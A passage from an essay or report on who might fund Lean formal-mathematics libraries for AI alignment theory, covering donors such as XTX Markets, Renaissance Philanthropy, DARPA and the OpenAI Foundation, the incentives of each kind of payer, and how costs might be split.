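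The most important donor since then has been Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. In 2025 he gave $5 million each to the Lean FRO and Mathlib (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). The Mathlib money started the Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers to work through the queue. XTX is also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) put at $31.5 million after a second commitment. Gerko's gifts and the fund total $41.5 million, well under half of Resolution's base grant.

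This support has an end date too. According to Convergent Research, the Lean FRO's parent organization, the FRO began a five-year mission in July 2023 and is meant to guide Lean towards supporting itself. Anyone who writes an alignment library now therefore relies on software whose main developer must find another source of support by the middle of 2028. It will probably find one, because so many companies use Lean.

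### Whether a mathematics grant could pay for alignment definitions

Alignment theorists could plausibly get money from Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, which invites individuals and teams anywhere in the world to apply and requires them to make their code and data public. The main 2026 round offered $100,000 to $1 million for 12 to 24 months of work but closed to new applicants in March. Seed grants of up to $100,000 are open all year, and one category covers datasets and benchmarks for training or testing AI systems on mathematical tasks.

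A bank of open questions about logical inductors would fit that category. Definitions without questions would be harder to justify, because they would not test anything. The fund has paid for statements without proofs before. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes a grant to Buzzard for hundreds of statements of recent theorems from top journals. *The Annals Challenge*, a post on Buzzard's blog Xena, reports that the team has produced a dataset of 50, all from the *Annals of Mathematics*, and had to write many new definitions, which Mathlib has accepted. An applicant from alignment theory would compete with theorems that mathematicians already know are important.

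Other funders of formal work have aims further from alignment theory. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called expMath to develop AI co-authors for pure mathematics that can propose useful abstractions and prove things about them. Agent foundations researchers would welcome such a tool, but the programme funds building it rather than work on their definitions. The OpenAI Foundation wants to become the leading philanthropic funder of formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software and hardware. OpenAI Foundation's *Program Director, Formal Methods* describes the purpose as defence against cyberattacks. It also mentions the constraints governing AI-enabled systems, so a proposal to verify a specific safeguard might win funding where a proposal to define an agent would not.

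### What each payer would want

AI companies have the strongest commercial interest in Lean. In July 2026 Amazon made the largest single donation in the Lean FRO's history, and Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes Amazon executives on the role of Lean proofs in training AI models. Harmonic, whose Aristotle model uses Lean to check its answers, gave the Lean FRO $300,000, which it announced in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. Companies have also begun to pay for work on particular subjects, such as the library of economic theory from Axiom that the Lean FRO lists among the events of June 2026.

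| Payer | What it gains | What it might distort |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment funders | More results from each theorist | Favouring definitions that suit their own research strategy |
| Mathematics funders | Better tools and new tests for provers | Favouring questions that are hard over ones that matter for safety |
| AI companies | Training data, publicity and safer products | Favouring definitions of safety that their own models can meet |
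| Volunteers | Reputation, and answers they personally want | Favouring whatever is fun and leaving the upkeep |

Funding from AI companies carries the most serious risk, because the companies would have a stake in the definitions of words such as "safe" and "aligned". The risk is small for a library of measure theory, where a company has nothing to gain from a bad definition and other mathematicians would notice one. Volunteers kept lowering the constant in the natural latents theorem without pay, but they are less likely to keep old files compiling, because that work gives them nothing to compete over.

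These differences are a reason to split the cost among funders. Mathematics funders and companies could pay for the general background that alignment theory lacks, such as complexity theory, since many other people want it too. That background could go in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating to keep a significant part of AI formalization open-source and under human direction. An alignment researcher could propose a plan for one missing subject and let the library's agents write and maintain the code.

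Alignment funders would then need to pay only for people to write and read the definitions specific to the theories they fund. They could hold back part of each grant until someone outside the original group has proved a theorem with the library, which would reward authors for writing definitions that others can use. They could also set aside a little money for upkeep after the grant ends, and stop paying it if nobody is using the library.
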